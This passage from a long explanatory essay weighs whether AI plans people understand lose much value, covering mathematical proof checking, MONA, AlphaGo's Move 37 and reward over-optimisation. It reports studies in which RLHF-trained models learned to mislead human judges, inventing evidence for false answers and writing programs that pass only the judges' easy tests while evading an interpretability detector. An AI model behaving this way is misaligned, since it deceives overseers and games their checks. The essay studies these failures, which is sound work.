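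Without a machine check, people have to read the arguments, and they can't keep up. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, that only one of those seven had a Lean proof, and that he said acceptance would take time. Later in October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, but withheld the proof while a committee of five physicists tried to verify it.

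### What could play this part for a medical plan

Lean can check proofs because mathematics has precise statements and rules that determine whether each step follows. Medicine has no set of rules for deriving, from what biologists already know, that a treatment will cure a disease without doing serious harm. But people could still check some parts of a plan without following how the AI arrived at them.

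| Part of the plan | Possible check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The software in a pump that delivers the drug | Machine-checked proof that it never exceeds a set dose | The set dose may be wrong for some patients |
| A claim that a compound blocks a certain protein | Experiments by several independent laboratories | Effects on proteins nobody tested |
| A claim that patients recover | Randomised trial | Rare or delayed harm |
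| A claim that the plan will change nothing else that matters | No complete check | Anything people forgot to ask about |

The first two checks would have considerable value. A laboratory can confirm that a compound blocks a protein even if nobody can follow the AI's reasons for choosing it. Software can verify that a pump stays within its dose limit at every possible setting, which no tester could do by hand.

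The comparison with mathematics fails in the last row. A proof establishes only its stated claim. A proof that a treatment destroys every cancer cell could be valid even if the treatment killed the patient. Stating everything people want from a cure is the same task as writing a complete objective, which Russell thinks nobody can do. Still, people can read a short statement and notice that it omits the patient's survival, which is much easier than reading a thousand-page plan.

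### Whether people can judge what they are shown

A readable plan helps only if people can tell whether it is good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a model to win people's approval but don't help those people judge it better.

In one task, a small language model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The judges, 35 people experienced in such reading, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write tests and run the program. The researchers didn't tell the judges whether the model had produced an answer before or after the training.

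They tried two sources of reward for the reading task and one for programming:

| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted judgements of careful readers | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Reading: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Programming: passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% |

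The models hardly became more correct. In the first case, the judges accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. For incorrect programs, the rate rose by 18.3 points.

Although nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone, those trained on the reading task selected or invented evidence and built consistent arguments for false answers. The programming task shows how this can happen. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate them, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, while the full standard averaged 34. The model learned to write programs that passed the judges' tests and failed the harder ones. Its programs were also less readable and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for.

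A poor check can be worse than none. In the earlier example, people accepted 10% of the checkable model's incorrect solutions. If they had accepted 65%, they would have acted on 54 right answers and 26 wrong ones. The opaque model gave 80 right and 20 wrong, so people would have incurred the legibility tax and acted on more wrong answers too.

These results come from small models and hurried judges. The reading questions were within human ability, since three to five people without a time limit had determined the right answer to each. But those people hadn't read the model's arguments, so their success doesn't show that more time would protect a judge from a misleading argument. People judging real treatments often have months to decide and can ask for more evidence.

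A difference between the two experiments helps to explain their results. Kirchner and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on solutions that had fooled it, and rewarded the helpful prover for convincing the verifier only if its solution was correct. When they instead rewarded the prover just for convincing the verifier, they found no significant improvement in people's judgements, though those data came from the flawed pilot. The comparison suggests that training a model to be convincing isn't enough, and that developers need some independent knowledge of which answers are right.

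Software may not catch the problem either. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flaws that other researchers deliberately trained a model to produce, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers that arose in these experiments.

More recent evidence comes from experts who had far more time. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems written by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. After experts rejected one attempt that OpenAI had been confident in, the company thought at least five were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The error in the October manuscripts also got past whatever checks OpenAI made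 before publication. In both cases, specialists found the mistake soon after they could read the argument. That is encouraging, though errors in these areas are hard to dispute once somebody points them out.

### Plans that may be too strong to check

Yudkowsky denies that checking could ever make a sufficiently powerful plan safe. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), he considers using an AI for something big enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems. People would need the AI for this only if it used knowledge they lack, at the very least the knowledge that a particular series of actions leads to the desired result. They then couldn't use their own knowledge of the world to work out everything the actions would do. He concludes that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI is much weaker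 than they are in that area, because they couldn't foresee as much about a plan from an equally clever human who was trying to trick them.

Part of this argument is weak because people who couldn't have found a plan may still be able to judge it if the AI also supplies the knowledge they lacked. For example, most people would have to try dozens of possibilities to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone told that the numbers are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the search can be beyond any existing computer, while the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second.

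A checker can confirm something they can't see. Suppose a man who can't tell red from green has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says they are different colours. The man holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man can be confident that the balls differ, even though he still can't see the difference. Kirchner and colleagues expect that letting a verifier question a prover over several rounds would help for related reasons, though the verifier in their own game had only one solution to judge.

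These examples answer the claim that a weaker mind can never check a stronger one. They answer Yudkowsky's point about foreseeing every effect less well, because a multiplication has no side effects. One good chain of evidence may be enough to show that a plan will work, but showing that it will do no serious harm means accounting for every effect it could have, including those nobody has thought of. A dishonest system could also leave out a harmful effect without lying about any of the effects it lists.

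The gap between prover and verifier may matter as well. Kirchner and colleagues found that training worked when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. When it was a ten-thousandth of the size, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. They suspect that a verifier can be too weak for the task, though they couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause. Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover, perhaps because a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a similar model. This is one small experiment on school mathematics, and nobody knows how the gap between people and a strongly superhuman system would compare.

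Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for the kind of plan he had in mind, which has to change the whole world and succeed the first time. A cure for one disease doesn't have to do either. People could also tell the AI in advance what form its answer must take, such as a single compound that a laboratory can make and doctors can stop prescribing. They would then have far fewer effects to check, and a small trial could reveal some of those they missed. By contrast, even a clear explanation of how a self-spreading vaccine works would leave people guessing how it might change after ten years of spreading.

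## How much is lost by using only plans people understand

Even with good explanations and reliable checks, people would have to turn down some plans that would have worked. The legibility tax measures this loss for school mathematics, and other measurements are possible in board games because the rules determine who has won. Nobody has measured the loss in medicine, and the evidence about disease is much less direct.

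### Where good plans go missing

Training with MONA loses plans mainly because the system never learns them, so there is no record that anything was lost. A committee that reviews finished proposals loses good plans by refusing those it can't follow. But it knows which plans it refused, so it could later test a sample and estimate how many would have worked.

People may also take years to study a good plan before they approve it. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, as Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology points out. If a treatment would prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay for study would result in about 100,000 preventable deaths. Far fewer people would die because of the study if it could be done during a trial that the treatment needs anyway.

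The value lost by using only plans people understand is the gap between the best outcome available without that restriction and the best available under it. The number of plans ruled out is a poor guide to this loss. If 100 equally good cures for a disease exist and people can understand one of them, ruling out the other 99 loses almost nothing. If only one cure exists and nobody can understand it, the restriction rules out the only cure. The loss therefore depends on whether the best plans tend to be the ones people can't understand.

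### Recognising a better plan

An overseer who can recognise a better plan than they could devise loses less than one whose system can only copy what they do. Farquhar and colleagues describe copying an expert as zero steps of improvement and MONA as one. A MONA system makes that improvement at every stage of a task, so the gains can add up.

Suppose a hospital team treats patients in two stages. It usually starts with treatment A and continues with its standard care, and 50 patients in 100 recover. If the team is shown treatment B, it correctly predicts that 60 would recover with the same standard care. Once patients have had B, the team can see that an unfamiliar follow-up, C, would raise the number to 80. Treatment D looks terrible, because only 20 patients would recover with any follow-up the team would choose. But 95 would recover if the team followed D with treatment E, which it would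 never think of using.

| How the system chooses | Treatment | Recoveries per 100 | Forgone value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the team | A, then usual care | 50 | 45 |
| Takes the step the team rates highest | B, then C | 80 | 15 |
| Searches without restriction, with an accurate score | D, then E | 95 | 0 |

The team loses D because it judges the treatment by what the team itself would do next. If it let the system explain E first, it might see the point of D and avoid the loss.

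A little evidence suggests that the middle row describes something real. In *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether MONA does better than letting the overseer choose the actions. A member of the MONA team replied that the models in the programming and loan experiments had improved during training by the standard the researchers really cared about. A copy of the model that only chose actions would have stayed at its starting level.

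That evidence is weak. The programming model started with instructions to write bad programs, so it may have improved partly by recovering an ability it already had. Both tasks also gave the models feedback that didn't come from an overseer's judgement, such as whether a program passed its tests.

### Move 37

The usual example of a plan that people would have missed comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually avoid such a move early in the game because it lets the opponent take secure territory along the side. AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000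 that a person would play there. AlphaGo won that game and the match, four games to one.

A quantilizer with human play as its base distribution and *q* at 1% would have played Move 37 at most once in 100 times.

Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would probably have missed AlphaGo's move too, because a human overseer could not have predicted how much it would help. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought the game was a better case for MONA than the researchers had suggested. Lee thought about the move for a long time rather than treating it as a blunder. The commentators called it unusual but seemed to grasp the idea once they saw it.

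Filan's account shows that experts could take Move 37 seriously, but an overseer would have to prefer it to the ordinary alternatives, because MONA strengthens the action that earns the most approval. If the experts gave Move 37 a 6 out of 10 and a conventional move a 7, the program would learn the conventional move. Filan said the experts didn't see why Move 37 was the best move and remained somewhat sceptical.

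The result would also depend on who the overseer was. Lindner expected a human expert to give the move a low rating because it was so unlike human play. Filan agreed that a strong amateur would do so, but thought a top professional in 2016 might have rated it highly. Lindner then suggested that a team of experts could debate the move before rating it, and thought a program might be able to learn the move that way.

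Filan thinks some of the openings that Go programs discovered are a better example of what people would miss. An opening move can look bad because the obvious reply seems to refute it. The program then answers with something the player hadn't considered, and after two or three such answers the first move turns out to be sound. Treatment D in the hospital example has the same structure. Filan thinks looking ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts about 200, would often be enough to see why the opening works. An overseer willing to study a short continuation might therefore reject far fewer of these openings than one who judged each move at a glance.

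Modern Go programs rate Move 37 as correct, but Filan notes that they rate some of AlphaGo's other strange moves as mistakes. People who remember only Move 37 will overestimate how much an overseer would lose by refusing all such moves.

### Testing the loss in Go

Filan proposed a direct test in which researchers would train a program like AlphaGo with MONA, using the judgement of a player of about 5-dan amateur strength as the approval. Such a player is very good but much weaker than a professional. An existing program of that strength could replace the human, perhaps with some ability to look ahead. The researchers would then see how far the new program surpassed its overseer, and how far it fell short of a program trained on winning and losing.

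Lindner called it a great experiment and thought somebody outside DeepMind could run it, since open versions of AlphaGo exist. No result appears to have been published. According to *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, the core team has moved on to other work, and Heath's follow-up used the small grid with the camera.

Researchers may be able to answer part of this question without training a program. A game of Go gives no reward until it ends, so a perfectly trained MONA program would play whichever legal move its overseer rated highest. There are never more than 361 legal moves, so a researcher could have the amateur-level program rate them all.

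Such a program might even play worse than the amateur. MONA's guarantee of doing at least as well as an expert assumes accurate ratings. Real ratings contain errors, and the highest of several hundred ratings tends to be much too high. Suppose 300 moves are equally good, and the amateur's estimates of the chance of winning have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The top-rated move will be overrated by about 14 points on average. If some of the 300 are blunders, one of them could easily get the highest rating. Looking ahead would expose some of these mistakes.

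The experiment would give an unusually clean measure of the value lost because the two programs could play each other thousands of times. It would be much less informative about tasks without clear wins and losses.

### Teaching people to recognise more

What people can recognise also changes as they learn. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues compared more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a strong program would have played. The quality of human decisions rose significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also departed from established sequences more often, and their new moves were better than before.

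So limiting AI to plans people understand might lose less value over time, as people learn from what AI systems do. But Go players learned from programs that searched without this limit. If every program had been limited to moves that professionals approved of in 2016, the professionals would have had fewer surprising moves to study. Some of the players' improvement may also come from memorising the programs' openings, which doesn't require understanding them.

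Lisa Schut and colleagues tested teaching more directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing only against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that seemed to represent concepts guiding its moves. They kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that were not already common in human play.

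Four grandmasters then solved chess positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. This suggests that people could learn some of what looks opaque in a strong system. But with only four players and no comparison group, practice could explain part of the improvement.

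The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded most of the candidate concepts when the weaker program failed to learn them. Some of the discarded concepts may have been meaningless patterns, but others may have been the sort of knowledge that would be lost by using only plans people understand.

### When people have to carry out the plan

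An unrestricted plan can be worth less than its score suggests if people have to finish it. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) compares two estimates of what a chess position is worth. One comes from a model trained on large numbers of human games and estimates the position's value if people play the remaining moves. The other comes from Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, and approximates the value under the best possible play.

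Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A sharp sacrifice might be worth 0.9 on average if Stockfish played the rest of the game, but 0.4 if a club player did. A quieter move might be worth 0.7 with Stockfish and 0.6 with the club player. Choosing the quiet move would then gain the club player 0.2 on average, though anyone who judged the moves by Stockfish's results would count it as a loss of 0.2.

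In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Karim Hamade and colleagues trained chess engines to play with a weaker teammate. In one game, chance decided before each turn whether the engine or its partner would move. In another, the engine named the type of piece and the partner chose the move. The trained engines did better in these games than a conventional engine that was much stronger at ordinary chess. The partners were programs, including ones that imitated amateur players, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do with such engines.

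The same reasoning applies to a surgical technique or a year-long public health programme, which people have to adapt when something unexpected happens. In these cases, some of the value that people seem to lose by choosing a plan they understand was never available. This reasoning doesn't apply to a pill that works without anyone's skill, or to a plan that the AI carries out alone.

### Whether more intelligence would cure cancer

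Restricting AI can lose at most the cures that unrestricted AI would have added, provided restricted AI does no worse than people do now. In *AI vs Cancer* (2026), the physician Emilia Javorsky argues that superintelligence would add far fewer cures than its developers promise. As the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* summarises her argument, biology's complexity, poor data and misaligned incentives are greater obstacles than a lack of intelligence.

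Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, now takes 73 days. The number of approved treatments has not risen to match. She said there are already more scientists than laboratories can support, so adding intelligence would not remove the shortage of experiments. Biology also has no first principles comparable to those an AI can reason from in mathematics and physics. Cancer is especially hard because it varies between patients and within a single tumour, and it changes over time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *F Cancer* that he agrees with a lot of her essay, especially its objection to technosolutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve such problems.

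She is enthusiastic about AI tools for narrower tasks where good data exist. For example, an AI can learn to detect breast cancer because radiologists have labelled large collections of images. Another can predict whether a compound is toxic by comparing it with compounds already tested. People can check these tools against known cases, so a rule requiring checkable answers would probably take away little of their value.

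Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* mocks the obvious reply that billions of superintelligent systems with robot laboratories would design better experiments and need fewer measurements. A more serious version of that reply is that when experiments are scarce, it matters more which ones people choose. Suppose researchers can afford to take 100 drugs into human trials and 10 succeed. If an AI chose candidates so well that 50 succeeded, patients would get five times as many new drugs, even if every trial took as long as before. The rapid growth of medical knowledge doesn't weaken this argument either, because a literature too large for any human to read is a good reason to use an AI that can read more of it.

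How far the success rate could rise is uncertain. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that most AI systems for drug development learn from laboratory and animal experiments, which represent human biology imperfectly. Without much more data from people, these systems are unlikely to predict trial results with near-certainty. Researchers would still have to show that even a perfect drug candidate helps patients.

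How much is lost depends on how much of any improvement would come from choices people can't follow. If an unrestricted AI could raise the number of successful drugs from 10 to 50, and an AI limited to understandable proposals could raise it to 40, we would lose 10 drugs by restricting it. If Javorsky is right and the unrestricted AI could reach only 15, we would lose at most 5. Nobody knows how many drugs either AI would produce. Her argument is a good reason to expect a smaller loss in the near future, but it is weaker for a superintelligent system that could also improve how people collect data.

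### A drug that an AI found

The drug rentosertib shows that AI can contribute to a new treatment that people can still understand. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. One AI system searched biological data for proteins a drug might target and proposed one called TNIK. Another helped design a molecule that blocks TNIK.

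In *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported the first trial of the drug in patients with the disease. They gave 71 patients in China a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and the share of patients with at least one adverse event was broadly similar across the groups. They also measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest once-daily dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

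The results are encouraging, but the trial was very small, with 18 patients in the highest-dose group and 17 on placebo. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

Pharmacologists could follow the rationale for rentosertib. TNIK takes part in signaling between and within cells that promotes scarring, so blocking it might slow the disease. Researchers tested that idea in cells and animals before giving the drug to patients. They could judge the protein the AI proposed without knowing how it had ranked thousands of others. A rule that allows only understandable plans would therefore allow rentosertib, though a rule that also required people to understand the search might not.

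One drug can't show that understandable treatments are usually good enough. Companies, ethics committees and regulators all prefer treatments with a biological rationale, so the AI-found drugs that reach patients will tend to have one. A compound that would have worked better, but that no one could explain, might never have been made.

### Safe programs that no rulebook can approve

In one setting, it can be proved that a cautious rule must reject something safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one and decides whether it may run. A safe program is one that never performs a forbidden action. The gatekeeper has a finite rulebook and may approve a program only if there is finite, machine-checkable evidence that it is safe. The rulebook must also be sound, meaning it never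 approves an unsafe program.

Pérez-Acle proves that every such rulebook leaves out some safe programs. One way to show this is to write a program that knows the rulebook and its own code:

1. The program searches for evidence that would lead the rulebook to approve it.
2. If it finds any, it performs the forbidden action.
3. If it finds none, it goes on searching and does nothing else.

If the rulebook could approve this program, the program would eventually find the evidence and perform the forbidden action. A sound rulebook therefore can't approve this program. The search then never succeeds and the program never does anything forbidden, so the rulebook has excluded a safe program.

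Adding that program to the approved list doesn't solve the problem, because the longer rulebook leaves out another program of the same kind. Every sound rulebook therefore omits infinitely many safe programs. Some of them consist of only a copy of the rulebook and a few more instructions. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple rulebooks of 64 to 409 characters, and the added instructions took about 940 characters each time.

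The proof assumes that the programming language can express any computation, that programs have unlimited time and memory, and that the gatekeeper must approve or refuse each program without altering it. If programs had a time limit, the gatekeeper could decide every case by running the program in isolation until the time ran out, but no checker that is always right could be much faster than that on every program. The proof also assumes that the forbidden action is a specific event a computer can identify, which leaves out most of what people mean by harm.

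The theorem doesn't establish what share of safe programs a rulebook must omit. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. For the rule against a forbidden action, methods that classified a program only when the answer could be proved settled 98.2% of them. For a rule against revealing a secret, they settled 42.6% of the programs whose correct classification he could establish. He concludes that the difficulty rarely arises with ordinary programs but always arises with programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. Short, arbitrary programs may be a poor guide to what a capable AI would write, though.

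Cruder rules can lose much more. Pérez-Acle also studied small models with a limited number of states, which a computer can classify exactly. A simple list that refused any model containing the forbidden action admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. The exact method would have avoided this loss, which came from using a rule that was easier to apply.

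Even if people knew the true share of omitted programs, they couldn't tell from it how much value they lose. The program in the proof searches forever and never produces anything, so people lose nothing by refusing it. Other omitted programs may have harmless substitutes. If a program is safe but nobody can prove it, an engineer can remove the forbidden instruction and approve the new version, which will behave the same way because the original would never have used that instruction. With this kind of rule, people could keep all the useful behaviour while refusing infinitely many programs.

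A treatment doctors don't understand is harder to fix. They can't remove the part that would harm a patient unless they know which part it is, and that part may also be what cures the disease.

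## How often hard optimisation produces harmful results

Rejecting plans that people can't understand is worth the lost cures only if some of those plans would have done serious harm. Nobody has counted how often they would. The evidence is mathematical results about systems that maximise a flawed score, experiments that measure the effect of doing this in language models, and a growing record of AI systems cheating on tests.

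### Why the top score is usually too high

Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody games the measure. Suppose each drug's true value is the roll of one die, the error in its score is the roll of a second die, and researchers see only the total. The average drug has a true value of 3.5 and an error of 3.5. For a drug that scores 10, the true value and error must be 4 and 6, 5 and 5, or 6 and 4, so each averages 5. Researchers who pick a high-scoring drug therefore get, on average, both a better drug and a larger error than if they had picked at random.

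The split depends on how much the true values and the errors vary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where the two are independent and both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. If *V* is the true value, *E* the error and *s* the score, all measured from their averages, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{score} = s] = s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

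If the variance is 9 for the drugs' true quality and 16 for the measurement error, a drug that scores 20 points above average is really about 7.2 points better, and the other 12.8 points are error. The researchers will be disappointed, but they were still right to pick the top drug, and a wider search would find a better one.

### When the errors have heavy tails

That reassuring result depends on very large errors being very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than they would on any exponential curve. Heights are light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, but financial returns are heavy-tailed.

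The two cases below show how much this matters. In both, true values follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The light-tailed errors follow the same distribution. For any number *x* above 1, a heavy-tailed error is larger than *x* with probability 1/*x*².

| | Best of 1,000 drugs | Best of 1,000,000 drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed errors: true value of the winner | 2.3 | 3.4 |
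| Light-tailed errors: error in its score | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed errors: true value of the winner | Under 0.1 | About 0.003 |
| Heavy-tailed errors: typical error in its score | About 40 | About 1,200 |

If the errors are heavy-tailed, the drug with the highest score is the one with the largest error. Searching a thousand times harder makes the top score much higher, but brings that drug's true value even closer to that of a drug picked at random.

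*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for language models trained with a penalty on KL divergence from a base model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no ceiling, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any score while being no more useful than the base model, and the penalty does little to prevent this. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, a base model would make an error above one million about once in a trillion answers. Training that raised this rate to once in 100,000 would add at least 10 to the average score, at a divergence of less than 0.0002 nats. By comparison, the limits in the experiment with the silent teacher were 10 and 20 nats.

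The search in this result achieves nothing but also does no harm, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for it. Kwa and colleagues find a similar result when a system picks at random among all the options above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, the true value of the system's choice falls back to the ordinary average.

They also tested which kind of error real systems are likely to have. They used two open reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer, to score tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one was so unnatural that using it 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of divergence from the original model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is fairly good news, though the models were small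 and no search could cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

Light tails don't guarantee a good result if the size of the error depends on the true value. In one example, drugs within one standard deviation of average quality have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other drugs are measured perfectly. Although the errors average zero at every level of quality, nearly every drug that scores above 6 is mediocre, because about one drug in 800 scores that high through a lucky error and only one in a billion is that good.

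### Goods that the score leaves out

Random error can make a search useless, but a search does harm only if something people value gets worse as the score improves. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this is bound to happen. In the paper's model, people value several goods, the AI's objective includes only some of them, and all the goods compete for limited resources.

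Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective, because the other two are hard to measure. Suppose the system starts with plenty of the goods that the objective omits, and that no good can fall below zero:

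| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes people better off, because it takes from goods they have plenty of. It continues past the midpoint because, as long as any diversity or well-being is left, it can raise its score by trading a little of it for more revenue. It can stop only when the goods omitted from its objective have reached their minimum. Russell's ocean catalyst uses up oxygen for the same reason.

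Reducing an omitted good to its minimum isn't always disastrous, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it leaves people arbitrarily worse off if two further conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is roughly what happens when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last. Second, at least one omitted good must have a very low minimum. Oxygen in the air, for example, can fall low enough to kill everyone, whereas diversity of content can't fall very far.

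The proof also assumes that the system keeps optimising until it approaches the highest possible score, that nobody changes the objective, and that every good competes with every other. The last assumption is much more plausible for a system that runs a hospital than for a program that only searches for molecules on a computer. Staff, beds and money that the hospital spends on one goal are unavailable for others, whereas the search program has little opportunity to take away other things people need, such as oxygen.

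The result can be good if people can change the objective as they go, provided they can see what is happening and the system neither wastes resources nor changes the world faster than they can respond. If the system could waste resources, the safest choice in the model would be to switch it off immediately. Keeping constant the goods the objective leaves out would also work, but designers would need to know what those goods are.

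Even a small mistake in the objective can lead to a harmful result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which the objective is right except that it also gives a small reward for a means to the real goal. Suppose a system gets a reward of 100 for finishing a cure, but must then spend 1,000 steps on routine work that earns nothing. It also gets 5 for every step it holds on to a promising lead. Finishing cures earns only about 0.1 per step on average, so the system holds on to its lead forever and never finishes a cure.

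### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in 2022, using models far weaker than today's. Collecting enough human ratings would have been very expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its score as the true value of an answer. They used this model to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models to predict those choices. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers to score well on a proxy while tracking the gold score.

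They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

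The number α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation later lowers the result. Both numbers differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The second formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

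Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula. The true reward peaks at 1.25, when the proxy picks the best of about 1,400 answers. It is still 1.16 with 60,000 answers, and the whole gain is lost only at about 200 billion answers. So over-optimisation can occur and still do little damage over the range a developer is likely to use.

The proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. Developers outside such an experiment have no gold model, so they would see only the rising proxy score unless they checked the answers another way.

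Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because under the earlier formula a higher score always means a higher true value on average. Gao and colleagues think the proxies failed on answers unlike those they had learned from. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that answers with the largest errors tend to be worse, which would explain why light-tailed reward models can still lead to over-optimisation.

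Larger proxy models and more data both improved the results. The researchers also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but it peaked at almost the same divergence, and its proxy score exceeded its gold score by almost the same amount. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable system always exploits its score more, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

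### What later work confirms and changes

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results well, but a simple quadratic in *d* fitted them about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact equation.

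Developers can slow over-optimisation by collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model as they go. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds adds β*d* ln *k* to the final reward. Going from 10 rounds to 100 would therefore add only as much as going from 1 to 10. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also notes these diminishing gains, and adds that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make a judge harder to exploit.

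The most substantial revision concerns how much people have told the system about what they want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. Both their theory and their experiments suggest that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

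$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds about ln *M*, further search has nothing reliable to go on. To make twice as much divergence useful, developers would need to square the number of comparisons, from a thousand to a million, for example.

The experiments support slow growth more firmly than they support this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, but a version with ln *M* without the square root explained 99.0%. The theory also assumes that true values follow a normal distribution, and the gold model was again an AI system rather than a group of people.

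If the result holds more widely, it strengthens the case for limiting search in medicine, where feedback is scarce. A system that has learned from a few hundred trials may soon reach the point where searching harder adds nothing. Aouad and colleagues put an upper limit on the benefit of searching harder, but they don't show how bad a plan beyond that point would be.

### Cheating in current systems

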